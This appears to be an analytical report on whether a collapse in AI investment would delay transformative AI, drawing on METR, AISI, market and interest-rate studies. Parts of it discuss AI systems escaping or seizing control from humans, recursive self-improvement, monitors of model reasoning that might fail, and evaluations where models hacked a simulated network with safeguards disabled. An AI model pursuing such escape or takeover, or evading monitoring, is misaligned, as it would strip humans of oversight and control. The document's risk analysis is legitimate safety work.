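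Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Other analyses of the data put the new rate at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

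The blogger nostalgebraist suspects a simpler cause, which is that Anthropic may have had the same one-off speed-up that OpenAI had a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to help much. Human ideas explain some of Anthropic's gains. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that improved unusually fast on its predecessors, the company credited the advances it could identify to human research.

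OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact.

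Even if the acceleration is real, it may have little to do with AIs doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. It could do this quickly because it had a compute overhang, a stock of unused or cheap computing power that lets capabilities jump when developers find a better method. If gw is right, a bust would not rule out sudden progress, because a developer with a large stock of chips could make a similar jump while its spending was falling.

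A faster fall in loss also does not mean an equally large change in what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. General capability indexes do not show the same break, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written Swedish news article. METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

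The Anthropic assessment is the best evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. But Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing quickly during the period METR studied. Nobody has yet observed AI-assisted research at a leading developer whose compute had nearly stopped growing.

### Why automated research still uses chips

AI models that do research run on chips, so a developer needs more computing power to run more of them or to have them think for longer. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running those models are not available for experiments or training.

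Experiments also take time, however fast the researcher thinks. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five spent on ideas and programming and five on waiting for results. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the project's speed. To speed it up further, the AI would have to choose better experiments, learn the same things from smaller ones, or make the software that runs them more efficient. Some of these savings are limited. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast.

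Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. In their first model, extra researchers make up for it easily. In their second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, researchers and compute are almost perfect complements, so doubling one without the other achieves practically nothing. The two models differ on whether small experiments reveal enough about large AI models, and the existing data cannot settle that. If the best methods look unimpressive at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest they may, the second model is more realistic.

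In a 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that shortages of data, experiments or compute could each make an acceleration fizzle out, but that the evidence for any of these is not overwhelming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also qualifies its claim, describing a trend towards AI that designs its own successor "given enough compute".

### How long a delay?

In the previous section's example of a bust, installed physical compute still more than doubles in 2027, then grows by 15% to 30% a year. This is more realistic than a sudden drop to 1.3-fold growth. The table shows how much longer the bust path would take to reach the same effective compute as each of three paths without a bust, assuming that efficiency triples each year while the boom lasts.

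| Algorithmic progress in the bust | Level a boom would reach by the end of 2027 | Level a boom would reach by the end of 2029 | Level by the end of 2029 if chip spending stopped growing after 2027 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency still triples each year | 0.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| Efficiency grows 1.73-fold a year from 2028 | 0.2 years | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Efficiency slows as much as compute does | 1.0 years | 7.3 years | 3.8 years |

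The seven-year delay requires a slump in chip spending that lasts well into the 2030s, and investment might recover before then. The table also uses the world's total compute as a proxy for what the leading developers have. If the bust let them double their share of it, the longest delay would fall to about four and a half years. But a deeper cut in spending would lengthen every delay.

The middle row seems the most likely. Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to expect slower algorithmic progress when compute grows slowly, but the gains from reinforcement learning and Anthropic's recent acceleration suggest that algorithmic progress doesn't depend entirely on compute growth. A reasonable central guess is therefore a delay of two and a half to three and a half years for AI that a boom would have produced in 2029, and a couple of months for AI that was due in 2027.

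Todd's estimate is a little lower than the central guess for 2029. He wrote in 2024 that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. But share prices can fall without any cut in spending, and the change in his forecast may partly reflect what a crash would tell him about demand for AI. For the loss of chips alone to cause a delay of a couple of years, spending would have to fall and stay down.

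In 2025, Mowshowitz expected a crash to have at most a modest effect on when dangerous superintelligence arrives. This makes most sense if such AI is close. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. If that is right, the 2027 column applies, and even the most pessimistic assumption about algorithms gives a delay of only a year. Someone who expects transformative AI in the mid-2030s should expect a bust to matter much more.

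A LessWrong reader doubted that the effects would be modest, because forecasts of rapid progress already assume enormous fundraising, both to build data centres and to pay skilled people to produce training data. Frightened investors might also refuse to fund projects that still made economic sense. This is a strong objection to any forecast that extends the boom to 2029 and then assumes progress doesn't depend on the money. Another reader answered that the American or Chinese government could pay instead.

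Replacing half of what the four largest spenders plan for 2026 would cost about $365 billion a year, which is a lot even for those governments. Supporting a single developer would cost far less. Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure, for example, was equivalent to about $40 billion a year. But that amount would only maintain the developer's current computing power, and in most of these estimates the delay occurs because computing power nearly stops growing.

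## What does a bust reveal about how far AI can go?

A bust could change a forecast without reducing the supply of chips, if it is evidence that AI has less potential than people thought. This indicator effect is probably small, because most possible causes of a bust have little to do with the limits of the technology, and researchers can test AI models directly instead of guessing their abilities from share prices. The main exception is a bust that happens because customers tried AI and found that it does not do the work.

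### The case for a large update

In October 2025, a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether a burst bubble would change people's minds, and thought that it should. Investors pay for data centres because they expect AI to make workers much more productive. The participant thought this would probably never happen, because language models have fundamental weaknesses and making them larger was becoming less effective. Each tenfold increase in computing power achieved less than the last and cost more than companies could easily afford, and developers were running out of text to train on. On this view, a crash happens when investors discover limits that already existed. But a method can work and still be too expensive to fund, so a crash caused by cost alone would not confirm that language models have these weaknesses.

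*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a LessWrong post, argues that if there is a bubble, large language models (LLMs) are not a quick path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because there would be no bubble if they were. The post lists signs of a bubble, including poor returns for businesses that use AI, no surge in new products, and models that keep making things up.

The logic is valid, so the argument depends on the claim that a quick path to AGI rules out a bubble. That claim is true only if AI companies keep a good share of the profits and receive them before their debts fall due.

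According to the post itself, a bubble only means that AI companies cannot earn enough to justify their investments, and AI could be "completely transformational" in the middle of one, because cheap open models limit what the leading companies can charge. Suppose a leading model does a job worth $100 to a customer, and an open-weight model does it slightly worse, producing $90 of value for $6. The customer gains $84 by using the open-weight model, so the leading developer cannot charge more than $16, however much it spent on training. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models in early December.

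Even if a company with AGI started its own law firms and drug companies instead of selling access, a rival three months behind could soon do the same.

A company whose loans fall due in 2029 can go bankrupt even if it is right about what AI will earn in 2032. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer dismisses fears of AI-induced extinction as speculative and calls for politicians to reject AI hype. Yet Scherer also thinks a crash is likely even if AI proves transformative in the long run, because many data-centre loans mature within the next few years.

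Fast progress can itself cause losses. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested treating each AI model as equipment that loses its value quickly. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and brings in $1 billion a month after running costs. The developer loses $1 billion if a better model replaces it after four months, but makes $7 billion if it stays competitive for a year. A plateau in capabilities could therefore make AI companies more profitable, at least for a while, so heavy losses are not a reliable sign that the technology has stalled.

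### What each cause would show

How much a bust reveals about AI depends on why it happened.

| Cause of the bust | Likely sign of it | Evidence that AI is near its limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Other shares with distant profits fall too | Almost none |
| Price competition from cheap models | Prices fall while use keeps growing | Almost none |
| Slow adoption | Few companies have reorganised their work around AI | Weak, unless customers tried it and stopped |
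| Capability plateau | Models trained with far more computing power score hardly any better | Strong |
| Supply shock | Chip rents rise | Almost none |
| Political limits on data centres | Chip rents rise and companies still want to build | Almost none |
| Fear of a safety-driven slowdown | Chipmakers' shares fall more than those of their biggest customers | None, and perhaps the reverse |

Higher interest rates lower the price of AI shares because most of the profits investors hope for are many years away. A profit of $10 billion in 15 years is worth about $3.15 billion today at an interest rate of 8%, but only $2.75 billion at 9%. Its value today falls by 13% even if everyone's expectations of what AI will do stay the same.

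Chip rents help to show whether a bust comes from short supply or weak demand. Rents fall if customers lose interest, but rise if a crisis in Taiwan or a ban on new data centres stops construction, because the chips already in place become more valuable. Some people want such a ban because they think AI is too powerful. Scherer notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose latest book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports a moratorium on data-centre construction.

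Slow adoption is harder to interpret. A tool can be very good at its part of a job and still add little, because people have to do the rest at the old speed. The LessWrong post's author guessed in the discussion that having AI write half of Google's code might raise the company's productivity by about 10%, since programmers still have to review the code and make it work with everything else. A company that is slow to buy such a tool may just be waiting until it has reorganised the rest of the job.

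If new models stopped improving, that would be strong evidence about how far AI can go. Developers and outside testers would probably notice before most investors did, so they would learn little from the later fall in share prices.

Shares can also fall because AI seems too capable, if investors fear a safety-driven slowdown. The trading session of 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development, looks like an example, though there was plenty of other bad news. Roytburg reports that oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government debt had touched 5%, and investors were starting to expect a rise in interest rates that week.

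Higher oil prices and interest rates would normally hurt Alphabet and Microsoft too, yet both rose that morning while chipmakers fell. We would expect this if investors thought the big cloud companies might soon buy fewer chips. Fear of a slowdown therefore probably explains why the shares moved in opposite directions, though it may not explain all of the chipmakers' losses. Amazon fell 1.6%, which doesn't fit the pattern neatly. Still, it would be backwards to read the chipmakers' losses as a sign that AI was reaching its limits.

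### Did investors ever expect transformative AI?

A fall in AI shares can mean that investors have given up on transformative AI only if they previously expected it. Share prices are a poor way to find out whether they did. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that AI that speeds up growth might raise profits, whereas AI that kills everyone would make shares worthless. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, which could lower share prices even as profits rose.

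Long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or to be dead by then. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

Judging by real interest rates, investors are not confident that AI will soon transform the economy. In March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, high for the past 20 years but within the historical range, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable* (2026) reports that by mid-July the yield on 30-year inflation-linked government bonds had reached 3.05%, the highest since the government reintroduced them in 2010. Chow and colleagues define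 transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If investors were sure this would happen within 30 years, real rates would be far higher.

However, rates of about 3% do not rule out a small chance that AI will transform the world. Suppose a 30-year bond would yield 3% if investors were sure that AI would not do this. Suppose also that the bond's payment is worthless if AI does transform the world, because the owner is either dead or so rich that the money does not matter. If investors see a 10% chance of such a transformation, they pay 10% less for the bond, which raises its yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance raises the yield by about 2.3 points.

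A 10% chance of transformative AI can still account for much of a share price; the hypothetical company's fair price fell by a quarter when the chance halved. So interest rates cannot rule out that AI share prices include a modest bet on transformative AI, and that investors drop part of that bet in a crash. If investors cut their estimate from 10% to 5%, the yield in the bond example would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points, which other news could easily hide. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026), for example, shows big jumps in inflation-linked yields after new US tariffs and after the start of the war between the US and Iran.

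Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued in a forum post that low real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or that investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Someone who believes investors made that mistake during the boom has little reason to trust their judgement about transformative AI in a crash.

The recent rise in real rates does not seem to come from AI. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used four estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail after temporary shocks pass. Such estimates have generally risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day periods around AI news, the four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

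Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, similarly found that long-term US bond yields fell around major AI model releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. They then repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often chance would produce the same result.

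Yields fell mainly around 17 releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress, judging by forecasters on the website Metaculus, who moved their expected date for general AI earlier. Yields showed no statistically significant change around the other 13. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, the result for the 17 releases had a p-value of 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time. A different test, which makes no assumption about how developers time their releases, gave weaker evidence, with a p-value of 0.12.

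Investors therefore seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predict. In a simple version of the standard theory, the average release would have lowered either expected economic growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected growth adds up to nearly 1.5 points a year. Andrews and Farboodi find effects this large surprising and discuss other explanations.

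One explanation for falling yields is that AI helps people who own shares and hurts people who depend on wages, so wage earners put more money into safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca's summary of such a model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that yields fall because faster growth makes government debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default.

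The kind of model released also seems to matter. Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose around open-weight model releases. This would fit Maresca's explanation if open-weight models spread the gains from AI more widely, but nobody has settled the question.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 around the AI releases they studied, whether the news about AI progress was good or bad. Share prices are noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect. But if Nvidia's share price does not reliably rise when transformative AI seems closer, a fall in that price is weak evidence that transformative AI is further away.

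### Counting the boom as well

Anyone who would lower their forecast after a crash should also raise it if a crash doesn't happen, because today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they would hold in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035 and a 25% chance of a crash next year. If a crash would lower their forecast to 44%, a year without one has to raise it to 52%, because 0.25 × 44 + 0.75 × 52 = 50.

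The two changes can differ in size. In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sceptic compared AI investment to chess. If computers could not play chess, AGI would clearly be a long way off, but IBM's Deep Blue played it very well in 1996 and AGI was still a long way off. The sceptic had read many analysts' reports and found that the analysts expected AI to be a fairly ordinary improvement on computers and the internet. The sceptic argued that if AI fails even at that, it cannot be close to AGI.

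This is a good reason to give a crash more weight than a boom, but only for people who did not expect the crash. Take someone who is 90% sure that AI shares will crash by the end of 2028 and gives transformative AI by 2035 a 10% chance. If a crash would lower that estimate to 8%, reaching the end of 2028 without one would have to raise it to 28%. The people who are most confident that there is a bubble should therefore change their estimates the least when it bursts. And if they predict a crash but give no date, they never have to raise their estimates.

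In 2026 a participant in the forum argued that Anthropic's rapid revenue growth was not evidence that AGI was near, because narrower AI can also make a lot of money. If that is right, a fall in revenue is weak evidence that AGI is far away, unless revenue fell because AI could not do even the narrower work.

### When tests make the market signal redundant

On 20 November 2026, in the middle of the sell-off in AI shares, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof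 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reported further computer checks that confirmed it.

Share prices might be useful evidence about AI's mathematical ability if nobody could test that ability directly. But once a computer has checked an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a fall in Nvidia's shares is no reason to think that AI is worse at mathematics.

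A test makes the market signal redundant only if it measures the ability in question and investors know nothing relevant that the testers have missed. The Riemann proof easily meets this standard for mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can run a company's accounts. Mathematicians can throw away any number of failed attempts because a computer can check each proof. A company that uses AI to pay 1,000 suppliers usually has no such check, so if the AI pays 990 of them correctly, somebody still has to find the ten mistakes.

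### What customers know that testers may miss

Small error rates add up in long jobs. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. Some tests are not designed to detect this. METR's best-known measure, for example, is based on tasks that a model completes half the time, a success rate far too low for work such as accounting.

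Commercial failure could reveal unreliability that the tests miss. Scherer argues that AI systems that carry out tasks on their own often repeat and amplify errors, and that some employers who said they had replaced workers with AI later quietly rehired them. Scherer also cites a 2025 study in which programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI, although they believed it had made them faster by about the same amount. According to the LessWrong post, which cites the same study, coding tools had improved since then. The study shows that users can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, so their enthusiasm during a boom is not very reliable evidence. Cancellations by many users who had measured the results would be more informative.

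Customers have not stopped paying for AI on a large scale in 2026. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, yet Fortune reported that the company's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue hardly grew in the autumn, but some of its customers may have preferred a competitor.

If a bust comes, it would help to know where the lost customers went. If they moved to open-weight models, the technology works and its makers are failing to keep the profits. If they went back to having people do the work, AI is less reliable than its test scores suggest, and forecasters should expect transformative AI later.

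Unreliability would also reduce some dangers more than others. An AI system that tried to take control from humans would probably have to carry out a long plan without a serious mistake, which frequent errors would make harder. But a criminal who uses AI to break into computer systems can discard failed attempts almost as easily as a mathematician can, and may need only one success.

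## Would a delay make advanced AI safer?

If a bust delays transformative AI by two or three years, people will probably be somewhat better prepared when it arrives, so they should be a little less likely to lose control of it. But existing AI models would remain, and if the bust came with a recession, companies might replace workers with AI sooner.

### What more time could buy

AI models have been improving faster than people can build tests for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to measure how well AI models can hack. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models broke into it the first time the institute tested them. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer. If models improved half as fast, a test like this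 would stay useful for about twice as long.

A delay could also give researchers more time to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the nonprofit AI Futures Project, who wants to replace the current race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making labs disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries. A bust would also slow research, but it wouldn't make labs more open and might leave fewer companies in control.

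Slower progress might also make political agreement easier. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, says that people currently have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous. If progress is gradual, they can later look at what existing systems can do. Ord thinks the US and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence.

A slowdown that affects every lab equally would also give the leader more time for testing. Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead of its closest rival. It can spend up to six months on extra tests before the rival catches up. If a bust halves the speed of both labs, the rival needs a year to cover the same distance, so the leader can do twice as much testing. But it might use the time to get further ahead instead.

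### Danger that builds up while people wait

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard to work out when a delay helps. State hazard is the danger of having a particular AI system in the world, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long the advance takes.

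A delay therefore adds months of state hazard, and the step to transformative AI remains just as dangerous unless people learn something useful in the meantime. In this simplified example, the step carries a 10% chance of catastrophe if it happens now. The table shows the total chance of catastrophe if it happens after a three-year delay.

| How quickly safety work halves the danger of the step | Existing systems carry a 0.01% chance of catastrophe a month | Existing systems carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a month |
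|---|---|---|
| Every 5 years | 6.9% | 9.9% |
| Every 20 years | 9.3% | 12.2% |

The example is slightly biased against delay because it assumes that transformative AI, if it goes well, immediately ends the danger from weaker systems. If that danger continues either way, waiting does not add to it, and the delay reduces the risk to 6.6% or 9.0%.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so all these numbers are guesses. The numbers in Gan's own scenario are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if nobody slows down, but a planned delay of up to a year reduces it to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which the plan works.

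A bust would probably achieve much less than this. In Gan's plan, the lab first moves all its computing power to safety research, instead of the 5% it uses at full speed. Computing power also keeps doubling every six months, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In the earlier example of a bust, computing power grows by only 15% to 30% a year after 2027, so a lab that waited a year would still need about 40% of its computing power to repeat that path.

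Safety researchers may learn more from advanced models than from today's, which is a reason to delay development later rather than now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He argues that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for people alive today, because they will otherwise die of something else. Under many assumptions, he advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

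This argument is about what benefits existing people and does not show that speed lowers the risk. According to a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom left out the perspective of someone who mainly wants to minimise existential risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's point about timing is relevant even to people who reject the rest of his argument. The delay caused by a bust in 2027 might end before the most useful models exist, and developers might then rush when those models arrive.

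An early delay would still help with work that does not need advanced models, such as training new researchers or negotiating a treaty.

### Cheap chips and a different kind of AI

A compute overhang could cancel some of the benefit. Suppose that after a bust, nobody can raise enough money to train a model on more than 1% of the world's AI chips. Then someone discovers a better method, investors return, and a developer rents 20% of the chips within a few months. That is a 20-fold increase in training compute, which would have taken about two years at the long-run rate of fourfold a year. Safety researchers would have spent the extra years studying much weaker models.

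A LessWrong user worried that a bust might replace large language models with something harder to understand. The user pointed out that people at least know roughly what these models can and cannot do. The models also need big data centres, so governments know where to find them, and several labs have similar models, which might help if one lab's model went rogue. A bust could make chips, energy and skilled staff cheap for many other projects. Some of these projects might find a kind of AI that needs less data and computing power, while others might speed up dangerous work in biology or weapons. Regulation would be harder, partly because the projects would be so scattered and many people would have stopped taking AI seriously.

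In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), the research group AI Impacts checked several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhangs. It looked for cases where progress stopped for an outside reason while an important input kept improving, then resumed faster than before because of the better input.

The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, drivers broke the record repeatedly for two years. The record did not quite return to its pre-war trend, and progress then stopped again. The American navy between the world wars came up as another possible case in a LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, but it did not change the study's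 conclusion that overhangs are uncommon.

AI Impacts was considering a government ban, not a bust. One of its explanations for the lack of overhangs is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. This doesn't apply to a bust, because investors can return as soon as they expect to make money. The other explanations apply at least as well to a bust. When excitement about a technology fades, skilled people leave the field and are slow to return. The technology's inputs may also improve more slowly if their main customers stop buying. AI companies are the main buyers of advanced chips, whereas racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

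The age of the chips also matters. If chips last four years, a new method discovered in 2028 could run on most of the chips bought during the boom, but one discovered in 2032 would have to run mostly on newer chips, which would be cheaper for the same performance. If computing power per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, $10 billion in 2032 would buy as much computing power as $48 billion did in 2026. However, a developer could spend the money quickly only if chipmakers had kept enough factories running.

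So a bust could lead to a jump in AI capabilities, but probably a smaller one than would follow a pause during which companies kept buying chips. If gw's explanation of OpenAI's recent improvement in pretraining is right, a modest overhang has already occurred at that company.

Chip ageing hardly matters if someone finds a new kind of AI that works on modest hardware. Some of today's safety methods, such as monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out, might not work on it. But someone could also find it during a boom, when far more people are paid to look for better methods, so a bust might affect who finds it more than whether anyone does.

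### Who would be left?

If richer companies took over what the failed labs left behind, the remaining labs would have fewer rivals and might find it easier to agree on safety rules. But they would also have more power, and a company or government could use AI to take permanent control of a country without ever losing control of the AI.

How dangerous this is depends on how progress resumes. If progress is steady, a lab one year behind stays about one year behind. Ord worries that if AI starts rapidly improving itself, the first lab to reach that point could end up many years' worth of progress ahead. A bust followed by an overhang would combine a small number of labs with a sudden jump in progress, which seems like the combination most likely to concentrate power.

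Governments might also stop a big lab from failing. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, argues against this and reports that the House Progressive Caucus does too. Baker points out that bankruptcy wipes out shareholders, but the useful parts of the business keep operating. Refusing a rescue might therefore slow a lab down without ending its work. A rescue would reduce the slowdown, but the government could require more testing in return.

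A bust might push AI companies towards military work. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American AI companies would cut staff, raise prices and look for more defence work, since government spending is more reliable than consumer subscriptions. Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all won Pentagon contracts in the summer of 2025. A shift towards secret military projects would make it harder for outsiders to check what the labs were building.

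Chatham House also thinks China could gain from a bust. Chinese AI developers have both state and private funding, and they have concentrated on cheap open models and practical uses. If American companies retreated to rich customers and government contracts, Chinese ones could supply much of the rest of the world. Chatham House wrongly assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, but a bust could have the same effect for purely financial reasons.

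China's own crash in 2026 is mixed evidence for this argument. Chinese AI companies clearly depend on investors, but Baker notes that Chinese AI was gaining market share at the time.

The effect of a delay on catastrophic risk depends mainly on whether China would catch up. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead and estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A bust that mostly hit American labs and lasted several years could easily erase that lead. The American government might then fund a faster, less careful race. If the bust slowed both countries, the lead might last longer.

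### Would labs short of money take more risks?

A lab that is running out of cash has an obvious reason to release a model before it finishes testing. Delaying a release can cost far more than the tests themselves. By Constantin's figures, a typical Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra used $168 of computing, so the 12 runs cost very roughly $2,000. But a lab that expects to earn $1 billion a month from a new model gives up $1 billion if it tests for an extra month. It can avoid that loss by testing less or by ignoring problems it finds late.

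There is some evidence of this from other industries. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Airlines had safety regulators throughout that period, whereas AI developers decide most of their own testing.

The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team while cutting 10,000 jobs. The team had helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft was very profitable at the time and kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, but it was in a hurry to add OpenAI's models to its products. The case suggests that a lab may cut safety staff when it wants both to save money and to keep up with competitors.

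A shortage of money could also reduce the number of risky decisions. A lab that can afford one major new model a year instead of three has fewer releases to test and might test each one properly. It might also avoid an accident that would scare off its remaining customers. On balance, though, labs short of money seem more likely to test each model less thoroughly, particularly if their survival depends on the next release. Less thorough testing would make a delay less beneficial, though probably not enough by itself to make it harmful.

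### Models that already exist

A delay would do little to prevent misuse of AI that people can already use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over a simulated network in every completed run, although the network had strong security controls and AISI had not planted a way in. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network.

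The models would not perform this well for an ordinary user. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with attacks, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Breaking into one company is also far from a catastrophe. But the cost was so low that a criminal group with these abilities could attack a great many companies, and cheaper computing would make little difference to it.

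Safeguards protect less once anyone can download a model, because users can retrain it to ignore them. Raschka calculated the three-month gap for a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI, using a different index of general capability, finds that the gap has averaged four months since January.

The gap is larger in hacking, where Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. If that continues, anyone will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by around June 2027. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes one open-weight model that has already turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

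A bust in early 2027 would probably come too late to prevent this, since the developers have most of the chips they need. It might stop some later releases if investors wanted developers to charge for their best models instead of giving them away, but nobody could recall a model that thousands of people had copied.

Delay does give defences a chance to catch up. If attackers' models stop improving for a while, companies can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, provided they keep paying for security during a downturn. A bust should still hardly change the estimate of someone who is mainly worried about AI-assisted attacks in the next two years. Someone worried about an AI that escapes human control in 2032 has more reason to change theirs.

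### Recessions and automation

A bust could also bring forward the risk that people gradually lose their influence over companies and governments. They have that influence partly because those organisations need their work and taxes. If AI did nearly all the work, people might lose it even if no AI ever rebelled, and they might find it very hard to get back.

Research on earlier automation suggests that this process could speed up in a recession. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes a study by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu of the jobs most vulnerable to previous waves of automation. The share of Americans in these jobs fell between 1990 and 2017, and 88% of the decline happened during recessions or in the months just before and after them.

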